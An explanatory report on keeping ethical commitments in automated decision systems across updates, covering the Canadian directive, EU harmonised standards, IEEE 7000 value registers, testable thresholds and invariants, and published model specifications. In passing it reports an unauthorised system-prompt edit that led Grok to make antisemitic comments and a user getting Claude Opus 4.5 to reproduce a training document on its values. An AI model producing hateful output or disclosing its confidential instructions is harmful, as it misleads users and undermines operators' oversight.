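# Technical standards for keeping ethical commitments in automated decision systems across updates and decades

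## What does it mean for a decision system to keep its ethical commitments?

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which claimant receives a benefit, or how high a patient stands on a transplant list. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that produces a score for an officer to see before making the final decision. Systems can qualify whatever technique they use, whether hand-written rules or a neural network. Software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18 fixed in a regulation, is not covered because it doesn't replace anyone's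 judgment.

An ethical commitment is a stated obligation about how an automated decision system treats people, which its operator intends to keep in every version. A system has ethical continuity if its commitments still hold after updates, changes in the world and changes of operator, unless someone openly revised them. Open revision is an exception because people can argue with a decision to drop a commitment when an agency announces it and gives its reasons. Continuity is lost if, for example, an agency discovers that its system stopped keeping a commitment three years earlier.

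Decision systems don't keep their ethical commitments by default. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute and found that teams tended to assess ethical risk once during development and then forget about it. They mostly wrote ethical requirements as high-level aims that nobody could verify. One interviewee remarked that "whether the stuff works in 10 years, it's not under our control". The interviews show how easily a team can end up with nobody responsible for keeping a commitment. However, the sample is small, the interviewees mainly did research projects, and the study is five years old, so we can't infer from it how a benefits office works now.

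Take an imaginary benefits agency. Its software gives each applicant a score, and a cut-off on that score separates approvals from refusals. At launch the agency approves 50.0% of applicants in group A and 47.5% of applicants in group B, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 47.5 / 50.0 = 0.95. The agency makes three commitments:

1. The ratio will stay at or above 0.80.
2. A person can review every refusal.
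3. The system will never use health records.

The first commitment allows a larger gap between the groups than the one at launch. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the agency approves 500 from A and 475 from B. If A's rate stayed the same, approvals in B could drop to 400 before the ratio reached its floor, so the agency could refuse 75 more people without breaking the commitment. The ratio also constrains only how the groups compare, so an agency that approved 10.0% of A and 9.5% of B would also score 0.95.

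### Text, behaviour and the power to object

The claim that an agency "still keeps its commitments" could mean that the written promises are still in force, that the system still behaves as promised, or that applicants can still contest a decision and get it corrected. One of these can easily be true while another is false.

Suppose that after the agency retrains its model, B's approval rate falls to 37.5% and the ratio to 0.75. In the same year, a budget cut closes the review office. Only the text of the three promises remains, unchanged on the web page.

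Now suppose that new management deletes the page and closes the review office but leaves the model alone. The ratio stays at 0.95, and the model still doesn't use health records. Applicants are treated as before, but nobody owes them that treatment any more. If the next version lowered the ratio to 0.75, the change would break no promise, and applicants would have no office to complain to.

The power to object can also outlast the other two commitments. The page may be gone and the ratio may be 0.75 while a statute still gives every refused applicant a hearing before an officer who can reverse the decision. Officers can then correct bad refusals one at a time, but they can't easily notice the ratio, because reviewing forty refusals from group B doesn't show them how many people in group A were approved. Individual review is a good remedy for individual mistakes, but keeping the first commitment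 also requires someone to count approvals in both groups.

The April 2023 text of the Canadian directive treats these matters as separate duties, and a department could meet one while failing another. A department must monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, allow for human intervention where appropriate, and tell clients what recourse they have. For decisions with larger impacts, it must also give anyone refused a benefit a plain-language explanation. The directive requires testing for unintended bias before launch but sets no numerical minimum like the agency's 0.80, so a department that wanted one would have to add it. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring among the changes.

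Engineers may think more readily about how a system behaves than about how people can object to it. Lu and colleagues gave their interviewees a summary of Australia's AI ethics principles, which include contestability, meaning a timely process for people to challenge a system's use or output. Contestability came up in 8 of the 21 interviews, while reliability and safety came up in 19.

### Where change comes from

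A commitment can fail because of a change in the model, the data, the world, social norms or the operator.

A change to the model is the most obvious way a system can stop keeping a commitment. Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with a more accurate one, keeps the same cut-off, and finds that approvals in group B have dropped. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that the new version gets something wrong that the old version got right.

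Data can change while the design of the model stays the same. Another ministry starts sending the agency a fuller employment file with a column for sick leave, and the column goes into the next training run. The agency has broken its third commitment, although no one decided to use health records.

Sometimes a system's results change even though nobody has changed the system. For example, a factory that employed many people in group B closes, and their incomes become irregular. The model gives irregular incomes lower scores, as it always did, so B's approval rate falls to 39% and the ratio to 0.78. This gradual, undecided change is called drift. In *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh (2023) describe it as an ordinary hazard of machine learning, because models can degrade when the distribution of the data changes. They propose a design pattern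 called "Ethical Drift Detection" and surveyed experts about it, but it is a research proposal, still far from a requirement agreed by a standards body.

Changes in social norms are harder to monitor. At launch, everyone understood "health records" to mean doctors' and hospitals' files. Ten years later, most people might also include the sleep and step counts from a phone, which the agency has been using all along. The agency would then be breaking its promise as most people understand it, even though neither the software nor the wording of the promise has changed. Whether the commitment should follow the newer understanding depends on who has the authority to revise it.

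Finally, the agency hands the software to a housing department that employs no review officers, and the second commitment lapses on the day of the transfer.

The Canadian directive applies to systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, and to older systems that a department significantly modifies. According to the guide, significant modifications include upgrading a system's analytical capabilities, changing its client population, and giving it to a different department. They don't include security patches or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities and functioning much the same. All of these examples are things that a department does. The guide's lists are open-ended, but they don't mention a factory closure or a shift in what people regard as health data. The separate duty to monitor outcomes should catch the closure, but it's much less clear what would catch the shift in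 opinion, other than the directive's review every two years.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a standards body, that sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. The legal definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) adds that the document is for repeated or continuous application and that compliance is not compulsory. The EESC (2026), the committee through which employers, unions and civil society groups advise the EU, noted at a hearing in March that a standard can nevertheless become mandatory when EU law refers to it directly.

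The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) often publish standards jointly under the label ISO/IEC. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes standards. The EU regulation recognises ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standards bodies, but not the IEEE, so an IEEE document can be influential among engineers without being an "international standard" in the EU's sense. Europe has three standards bodies of its own. CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC often work together as CEN-CENELEC.

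According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the drafters are experts from industry, public authorities, consumer and environmental organisations, workers' representatives and universities. But when the European Commission has requested a standard, only the representatives of national standards bodies may decide to adopt, revise or withdraw it. The regulation obliges the European standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of consumer and social groups, which is weaker than giving them a vote. Applicants for benefits will therefore mostly take part in drafting through organisations that represent them, if they take part at all.

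Standards also differ in what they regulate, and this difference is probably the most important one for ethical continuity. A product standard sets properties of the product itself. If a standard contained the agency's 0.80 floor, a tester could run a set of applications through version 7 of the software and pass or fail it. A process standard prescribes the steps of a piece of work, and the tester checks whether the team took them. IEEE 7000, for example, prescribes steps for turning people's values into requirements. A management-system standard covers who in an organisation is responsible for what, which records the organisation keeps, and how it finds and corrects its faults. ISO 9001 does this for quality in general and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

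A product test covers only the version tested, so the next version needs a new test. A management system stays in place across versions, which makes it better suited to a lasting commitment, but it doesn't guarantee how any version behaves. The agency could in principle run its management system faultlessly and still release a version with a ratio of 0.75, if it had never made the floor one of its own requirements. Coverage also varies between management-system standards. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared such standards with the EU AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems. It found that ISO 9001 has no equivalent to the Act's requirement to monitor a system after release, and that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an evaluation of how the organisation performs. BSI has a commercial interest in showing that companies need a further standard, but the gap it identifies is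 real enough, because an organisation can perform well by its own measures while one of its systems drifts.

### Conformity assessment and harmonised standards

Conformity assessment means checking whether a system meets the requirements that apply to it. Depending on the rules, either the provider does this itself and declares the result, or an outside body does it. Either way, the assessor needs to know what counts as meeting a requirement, but laws tend to be written broadly.

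A harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request, is meant to fill in the detail. Under the regulation's procedure, the Commission specifies what the standard must contain and sets a deadline. The standards body has a month to accept or refuse the request. Experts draft the text, the national bodies adopt it, and the Commission and the standards bodies together check it against the request. If the text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

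That publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. A provider may comply some other way, but it then has to show that it meets those requirements without the help of the presumption.

The presumption of conformity covers legal requirements but not an operator's own promises. The AI Act sets no floor of 0.80 for approval ratios, so the agency could have the presumption on every point and still breach its first commitment.

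So far there is little basis for presuming conformity with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. One harmonised standard has appeared, EN 18286 on quality management, whose reference was published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Partly because standards were missing, legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Existing international standards haven't made up for the missing ones. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* reported in 2025 that nobody had offered the Commission a harmonised standard based on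 ISO/IEC work since March 2024, while the international bodies and the Commission were in litigation.

Such delays are normal. CEN-CENELEC cite a Commission evaluation that put the average time from request to publication in the Official Journal at 6.1 years in 2024. An agency that retrains its model every year would go through about six versions in that time. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut average development time from six years to four. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to them.

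The same proposal would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. This affects the power to object, because an applicant must be able to read a standard to argue that the agency has not followed it. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists its edition of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros.

### A standard for ethical continuity?

A general web search in October 2026 found no published standard with "ethical continuity" in its name. One may still exist, and a search of the ISO, IEEE and CEN-CENELEC catalogues would settle it.

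The standard whose title comes closest to this subject is Canadian. The CIO Strategy Council, a not-for-profit group of chief information officers, issued it in 2019 after a year's work with more than 100 experts, according to Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019). The AI Standards Hub's *CAN/CIOSC 101* gives its title as "Ethical design and use of automated decision systems". The current edition, which the Standards Council of Canada's *CAN/DGSI 101:2025* (2024) describes, covers the ethical design and use of artificial intelligence by small and medium organisations, typically those with fewer than 500 employees, though a note adds that larger ones may also benefit. A big benefits agency that built its commitments around the first edition would now be working from a standard meant mainly for smaller organisations.

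## How does an ethical value become an engineering requirement?

Between 2016 and 2021, a working group developed IEEE 7000-2021, the process standard for turning people's values into requirements. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), an article by the group's vice-chair Sarah Spiekermann, reports that 154 experts took part at some point and that 77 voted on the text, with 93% approval. ISO and the IEC then adopted the standard through a fast-track procedure as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

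Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, wrote the first draft of the standard. She and her colleagues call the wider method value-based engineering and have tested it in several case studies of their own. The standard has five processes. Four take a project from a rough plan to a design, and the fifth, transparency management, covers recording the work and communicating it to the people concerned.

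### From a rough plan to ranked values

The team begins with a concept of operations, a broad outline of what the organisation intends to do with the system. The benefits agency might plan for software to score each application, a cut-off to separate approvals from refusals, and officers to review refusals on request. The team then explores the context, including people who never use the software but are affected by its results, such as an applicant's children.

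Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, recommend that the description of the context also list the types of data and the flows between organisations. They want the analysis to include at least the partners whose systems connect directly to the one being designed. Such a list would help the agency keep its third commitment, never to use health records. If the agency had listed the columns it receives from the other ministry, the new column for sick leave would not have matched the list, although someone would still have had to check the incoming data against it.

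Next, the team asks stakeholders which values are at stake. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe three questions, each drawn from a moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: which values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to people's characters in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which principles do team members consider so important that they want society to preserve them?

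The standard encourages adding a fourth question if the local culture has an ethical tradition that these three miss. In answering the utilitarian question, the agency might identify families who lose their income because of a mistaken refusal. In answering the question about character, it might identify officers who stop using their own judgment because the score is always on the screen.

Stakeholders tend to answer in loose terms, so a facilitator, the "Value Lead", sorts their answers into core values and value demonstrators. A core value is central for this system in its context. A value demonstrator is a way in which a core value is shown or undermined. If the core value is privacy, for example, informed consent is one demonstrator and the sale of recordings is another. Stakeholders rarely name every demonstrator, so the team adds the missing ones from law and philosophy.

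Senior managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation avoids using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities. The team also checks the ranking against the law and international guidelines, which can move a value up. If a budget years later can't pay for both faster decisions and full reviews, new managers could look up which one their predecessors ranked higher.

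### From values to design decisions

The third process produces ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational and are more concrete than the values behind them. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of consent information that must be "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". They recommend adding thresholds where possible so that testers and certifiers can check whether the system meets them.

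In the fourth process, risk-based design, the team identifies the threats that could stop each requirement from being fulfilled. For each threat, it designs a control, which may be a software feature or an organisational policy. If a failure could damage someone's health, or if a regulator demands an impact assessment, the team also estimates how bad and how likely each threat is, chooses stronger controls accordingly, and documents the risk that remains.

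Here is how the agency might treat its second commitment, that a person can review every refusal. The entries are invented, but the levels come from the method.

| Number | Level | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Core value | Applicants can challenge a decision |
| 2.1 | Value demonstrator | Someone with the power to reverse a refusal looks at the case |
| 2.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | A review officer decides every requested review within one month |
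| 2.1.1, threat A | Threat | Officers simply copy the software's score |
| 2.1.1, control A | Design decision | The screen hides the score until the officer has written an opinion |
| 2.1.1, threat B | Threat | Requests outnumber the reviews that officers can complete |
| 2.1.1, control B | Design decision | The software stops issuing refusals when the queue exceeds one month's work |

Control A resembles a decision in the paper's case study of a telemedicine start-up. The chief executive wanted equal access to specialists, and one threat to equality was that doctors might take less care over uninsured patients. One possible design decision was to leave insurance status off the doctor's screen.

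Control B is harsher. It keeps the promise about reviews, but some applicants will wait longer for a first answer. Unlike a sentence on a web page, it also stops the software from refusing anyone if a budget cut closes the review office, because review capacity falls to zero. Refusals can resume only when a manager restores the office or removes the control.

Many requirements are not implemented in software. In the telemedicine study, the researchers derived five example requirements from the value of equality, and all five were organisational. The start-up needed specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price, and it could not meet that need through programming.

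### The value register

The value register records this chain. Each entry has a number linking it to the entry above, so a reader can trace a value to the design decisions that serve it, or a design decision back to the value behind it. This is called traceability. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) recommend that the register also record the stakeholders, their disagreements, and the people who signed off on the priorities.

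For ethical continuity, tracing a design decision back to the value behind it is probably more important than tracing the value forward to the decision. Ten years after launch, a programmer may notice that the review screen hides the score, conclude that this slows officers down, and propose showing it. With a register, the programmer can find entry 2.1.1 and see that showing the score would reopen a threat, instead of mistaking the hidden score for an old quirk.

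The register can also help with changes made elsewhere in the system. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 people a month, 60% of them ask for a review, and its officers can complete 600 reviews a month. A retrained model then refuses 1,200 people a month. Requests rise to 720, so the backlog grows by 120 a month and reaches 600 after five months. From then on, each new request waits behind at least a full month's work and the agency breaks its requirement, even though the review office has not changed. If the register had listed the refusal rate as an assumption behind entry 2.1.1, the people retraining the model would have had a reason to warn the officers first.

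Engineers already keep related records. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the people Lu and colleagues interviewed used ordinary development tools to keep earlier versions of their work. One interviewee wanted a log that nobody could alter after something had gone wrong. A version history shows what changed and when, but not necessarily which promise a feature was meant to keep. The register adds that information.

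The two records can be kept together. Context Mapper's *Value Registers* documents a modelling language for writing a register as code, using terms from IEEE 7000. A team could then store the register with the software and review edits to it in the same way as changes to the program.

### Which life-cycle stages the standard covers

The IEEE (2021) abstract lists two stages, "concept exploration and development". The scope clause of ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) adds that these cover system initiation, analysis and design. It does not list operation, maintenance or replacement.

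According to the overview, an organisation "can" repeat the analysis if a running system causes ethical problems, and it "can" apply the processes when it modifies a legacy system. The standard uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, and "can" only for a possibility. Under this wording, the agency may rerun the analysis when it retrains its model, but it doesn't have to.

Spiekermann acknowledges the ambiguity in the article, which describes guidance from a system's early conception through its development and, "depending on its reading", during later deployment. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which compares several ethics frameworks, gives the IEEE 7000 series a "Y" for data and training but a "P" (presumably "partial") for deployment and monitoring.

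The wider method goes beyond the standard's stated scope. The 2020 paper calls for stakeholder feedback after launch, a new description of the context once people are using the system, and monitoring of the controls throughout the system's life. The 2022 paper says that if a planned value doesn't appear, or an unexpected one does, the team can record it in the register and start another round of requirements and design. These are good recommendations for a system that will run for decades, but the 2020 paper predates the final standard, so an agency can't cite it as proof of what IEEE 7000 requires.

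The stated scope therefore leaves several matters to the agency. During operation, someone must compare live results with the thresholds, and the agency must decide how often. During maintenance, it needs a rule for how large a change must be before the analysis is repeated. When it replaces the system, it must ensure that the new supplier receives the register and accepts its entries, because otherwise the replacement project may start over with different stakeholders.

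The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness or privacy. According to Technology and Society, the working group decided early on that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, since this would have narrowed its mission considerably. An agency can use the standard's processes to conclude that it needs a minimum ratio of approval rates, but it will have to look elsewhere for how to choose that minimum and how to train a model that meets it.

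### What the case studies found

The most detailed published case is the telemedicine start-up, which planned to offer video consultations and refer patients to well-regarded specialists. Its business plan contained 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. In answering the three ethical questions, stakeholder representatives identified 214 potential negative effects on values and 253 positive ones. The researchers grouped these into 14 core values. The representatives had the most ideas when answering the utilitarian question, but their most original ideas came from the question about character, such as the worry that doctors who rate one another might become competitive and dishonest.

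The 2022 paper reports that students of innovation management identified 54 unique value violations and 63 positive values for a Viennese telemedicine start-up. These figures are much lower, and if this is the same case, as seems likely, the larger totals probably include many repeats. The paper also reports that participants in three case studies named 16 to 19 values each on average, and that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development.

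These results are decent evidence that structured questions help people think of more considerations. They are much weaker evidence that the resulting systems treat anyone better, because a count of possible harms doesn't show how many the design prevented. The researchers also helped write the standard. The 2022 paper doesn't follow any register through later versions of a system, so it doesn't show whether ethical commitments survive updates.

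A smaller student exercise compared two ways of finding values for an app that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who first read a list of common principles named privacy as the most important issue. Students who instead visited the shop and talked to customers found that the app's main value was helpfulness. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a sign that lists narrow people's thinking. They may be right, but only the second group visited the shop, so the visit could also explain the difference.

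The cases are more informative about effort and timing. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated in an interview that the method changes 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. The telemedicine start-up had already fixed its business purpose when the method was introduced, and management was reluctant to change that purpose. The authors accept that applying the method to an existing system takes heavy investment and often a different architecture, which is discouraging for an agency whose software is already fifteen years old.

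### Standards for repeating the analysis

ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the management-system standard for AI, fills part of the gap after release. It requires an organisation to assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society at planned intervals, and again when it proposes significant changes. *IEEE 7000-2021*, from the software-architecture site arc42, describes IEEE 7000 as the design process that feeds these assessments. Using the two standards together seems sensible, since each new assessment could check the earlier promises listed in the register. However, the organisation still sets the intervals and decides which changes are significant.

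ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a companion document, gives guidance on how to carry out an impact assessment, at which stages of a system's life to do so, and how to document it. It contains no requirements, so it can improve a repeated assessment but doesn't oblige anyone to carry one out.

IEEE 7003-2024 covers bias in algorithms, including how to select data for checking bias and how to state the boundaries within which developers have validated an algorithm. Stated boundaries would be useful when a system changes hands. If the agency had stated that it validated its model only on benefit applicants, the housing department could see that the validation did not cover its own tenants. Unlike EN 18286, none of these three standards gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

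### Can a process make a system ethical?

An organisation can follow every step of IEEE 7000 and still build a system that treats people badly, because the standard doesn't prescribe what is ethical. Managers have great influence over the ranking of values, and a team can set thresholds so low that any version will pass. In the telemedicine case, the researchers advised the chief executive to put knowledge-sharing among doctors first. He chose equality, which led to a different service with different technical priorities. Both choices were respectable, but the process would have supported either.

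ISO/IEC/IEEE state that using the standard "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply the standard and on their organisation's commitment to act on what they recommend.

Spiekermann and Winkler argue that the alternative, a fixed list of principles, is worse. Such a list is easier to audit, but it leaves out values that matter in a particular setting, such as compassion in a voice assistant, and avoiding the listed harms doesn't make a system good. As safeguards, they require that named executives openly endorse the priorities, that law and human rights set the outer limits, and that the team seriously consider not building the system.

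This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way of discovering values, but it works less well over decades because the safeguards rely heavily on particular people. The executive who endorsed the agency's priorities will retire, and a successor can run the same process with other stakeholders and reach a different ranking. Anyone who reads the register can see the change, but the register can't make the successor keep the old commitment. Applicants would therefore learn little from a certificate that the agency had followed IEEE 7000, unless it also listed the thresholds and showed that the version now deciding their cases meets them.

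## How can a commitment be written so that later versions can be tested against it?

A tester can check version 8 of the benefits software against a promise from version 1 only if the promise doesn't depend on how version 1 worked. Suppose the agency had promised that postcode would never carry more than a tenth of the weight in its scoring formula. That is easy to test until the agency replaces the formula with a neural network, which has no single weight for postcode. A promise about approvals, refusals or incoming data can still be tested, because every version has those. OpenAI follows the same principle in its Model Spec, a public text on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out training recipes because these may change while the desired behaviour stays the same.

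The agency can write a commitment as a threshold to measure the system against, as a formal rule that must hold in every state of the system (an invariant), as a rule that software outside the learned model enforces, or as natural-language text that developers use to train or grade a model. These forms differ in how much work each new model requires.

| Form | What survives a new model | What the agency must rebuild |
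|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | The number, the definition of the measure, the script that computes it | The measurements, on current applicants |
| Invariant | The rule | The check that every step of any new software respects it |
| Separate rule software | The rule and the code that enforces it | The connection to the new model |
| Natural-language text | The text and most of its test cases | The training, the grading, and tests for any clause that has changed |

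### A threshold for the approval ratio

The promise about approval ratios concerns counts, so a threshold suits it. But "the ratio will stay at or above 0.80" is too loose to test, because the agency could change what it counts. A tighter version would be:

> In every calendar quarter, group B's approval rate divided by group A's is at least 0.80. The approval rate is the number of approvals, before any review, divided by the number of applications received.

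Suppose 1,000 people in each group apply, and the agency approves 500 from A and 380 from B. The ratio is 0.76. If staff then close 60 of B's files as "incomplete" and leave them out of the total, B's rate becomes 380 / 940 = 40.4% and the ratio rises to 0.81. The agency now passes the test, although no applicant is better off. Including every application received in the total prevents this.

The same wording can apply to any replacement model because the threshold doesn't depend on how the model works internally. The agency does need new measurements, based on enough applications for the ratio to be reliable. Stored applications from the launch year are useful for comparing two versions, but the promise concerns the people applying now.

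### An invariant for reviews

An average won't do for the promise that a person can review every refusal, since a single refusal without a review breaks it. The agency can write an invariant instead:

> A refusal becomes final only after an officer with the power to reverse it has decided a review, or the applicant has missed the deadline to request one.

To check this, an engineer lists the states a case can be in (received, scored, provisionally refused, under review, final) and every step by which the software moves a case between them. The rule is true when a case arrives, because nobody has refused it yet. If the engineer can also show that no step can make the rule false, then it holds in every state the system can reach, however many cases there are. The check fails if even one step can break the rule, such as an overnight job that marks every file older than 90 days as final.

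If the learned model only produces the score, retraining it changes which cases end in refusal but adds no steps, so the old check still applies. New case-handling software needs a new check.

The invariant covers only what the software can record, and an officer may press "review decided" without opening the file. The one-month limit on reviews is harder to guarantee because it depends on staffing. In the design from the value register, the software stops issuing refusals when the queue exceeds one month's work, which is 600 reviews. If 590 requests are waiting and 40 other refused applicants still have time to ask, the queue can reach 630 without any further refusals. To keep the limit in every state, the software would have to count everyone who could still request a review. With 1,000 refusals a month and a month in which to request a review, the agency would need capacity for 1,000 reviews,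 although only about 600 people normally ask. Managers may reasonably prefer a threshold, such as 95% of reviews within a month, but they should then promise only that threshold.

### A filter for health records

The promise never to use health records concerns data, and separate software can enforce it before the data reach the model:

> The filter passes on only the columns on the approved list, both for training and for live decisions. No approved column comes from a doctor, a hospital or a record of sick leave.

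A list of approved columns is safer than a list of banned ones. A ban on anything named "health" would miss the other ministry's sick-leave column if it were called "absence code".

The filter still works if the new model receives its data at the same point. A supplier's product that fetches records directly from other ministries would bypass the filter, so the purchase contract has to forbid this. The filter also cannot stop a model from inferring illness from permitted data, such as long gaps in employment, and a more capable model may infer more from the same data. The agency could then keep its promise about health records while health affects more decisions than before.

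Software outside the model also needs protection against unannounced edits. Chatbot operators usually give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which staff can change without retraining the model. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan recalls that an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. A system prompt is weaker than a filter because the model may disregard it, but someone could edit the agency's approved list just as easily. Chan suggests that developers use hardware-signed attestation, a cryptographic check that lets outsiders verify that the prompt in use matches the published one. The agency could use the same check for its list.

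### How a promise can become impossible to keep

Some promises are possible to keep at launch and impossible later, even if nobody touches the software. Suppose the agency also promises that its decisions will be equally accurate for both groups. For each group, it needs four quantities:

- **p**, the base rate: the share of applicants who really qualify.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate: the share of unqualified applicants whom the software approves.
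- **FNR**, the false negative rate: the share of qualified applicants whom the software refuses.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value: the share of approved applicants who really qualify.

The agency promises that FPR, FNR and PPV will each be the same in group A as in group B. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who was studying scores that predict reoffending, published an identity that links the four quantities:

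FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose that half of the applicants in each group qualify at first, PPV is 0.8, and FNR is 0.2. Then a new employer hires many people from group B, and only 40% of B's remaining applicants qualify. The table shows 1,000 applicants from each group, with PPV and FNR unchanged.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 |
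| Qualified and approved | 400 | 320 |
| All approvals | 500 | 400 |
| Unqualified but approved | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 600 |
| FPR | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 80 / 600 = 0.133 |

The false positive rates were equal but now differ, and engineers can't fix this by retraining. If they hold B's FPR at 0.2 and its FNR at 0.2, the software approves 120 unqualified people and 320 qualified ones, so PPV falls to 320 / 440 = 0.73. If they hold FPR at 0.2 and PPV at 0.8, the 120 mistaken approvals must be a fifth of all approvals, which requires 480 correct ones, but only 400 people in the group qualify.

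Changing the rates for group A as well doesn't help. If both groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the identity gives them different false positive rates. The only useful exception is software that never approves an unqualified applicant, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

The same shift could also break the commitment to a minimum approval ratio. The ratio in the table is exactly 0.80, so any further fall in B's base rate would push it below the minimum, even if PPV and FNR stayed the same.

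So the agency should record the base rates as an assumption behind the promise, recheck them regularly, and decide in advance which rate may diverge. It might protect equal false negative rates first, because a wrongly refused family loses its income. The agency should make that choice when it ranks its values at the design stage, since the arithmetic shows that a choice is necessary but not which one to make. It will also have to investigate a sample of refusals in full, because otherwise it can't know how many of the people it refused qualified.

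### Texts that developers use to train and grade models

Suppose the agency starts using a language model to write its refusal letters. It wants the letters to be honest, clear and respectful, but nobody has a formula for respect. The agency can describe respect in a text with examples, as developers of language models do for such qualities. When a developer publishes such a text, it is called a model specification. Chan counts only two developers that have published one, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

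OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company announced that it would keep the source text in a public repository and add new versions there. Earlier versions, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from 27 October 2025, remain online under their dates, so outsiders can compare versions line by line.

Each rule in the Model Spec has an authority level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025, from highest to lowest, have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. A user-level rule is a default that an explicit instruction can override, and even hints from the context can override a guideline.

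The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* listed no later one by 24 November. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the text around five values, including honesty and respect for people's autonomy, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI also changed the level of a rule that matters for any system that acts on records. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has instructed models to minimise irreversible side effects and disclose them, and the new version makes this a user-level principle. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi identifies the change as a demotion from root level and regrets it, but also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

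Whoever is right, the change shows how a promise can stay in a text while its force changes. A tester who gave only ordinary instructions would probably see the same behaviour under both versions. To detect a difference, the tester would need a case where a user explicitly waives the protection.

Anthropic made a larger change in January 2026, when it replaced the constitution it had published in May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that it did so partly because Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations. The new text explains the reasons behind its guidance. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, although some absolute bans remain, including one on helping with biological weapons. In training, Anthropic uses the text to produce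 synthetic data and to rank the model's responses.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and says all other guidance should be consistent with it. It covers the general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. This scope statement was in the January text and still on the company's website in late November 2026. If an agency replaced a general model with a specialised one from the same company, part of the specification could therefore stop applying even though its text hadn't changed.

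The date on a text is also a poor guide to when a model's behaviour changed. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and published the full constitution only afterwards. OpenAI's text can describe behaviour that its models do not yet show, since the company usually aims to write it zero to three months ahead. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. To make an audit possible years later, the agency would need to record which version of the text was used to train each model.

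### Testing models against the texts

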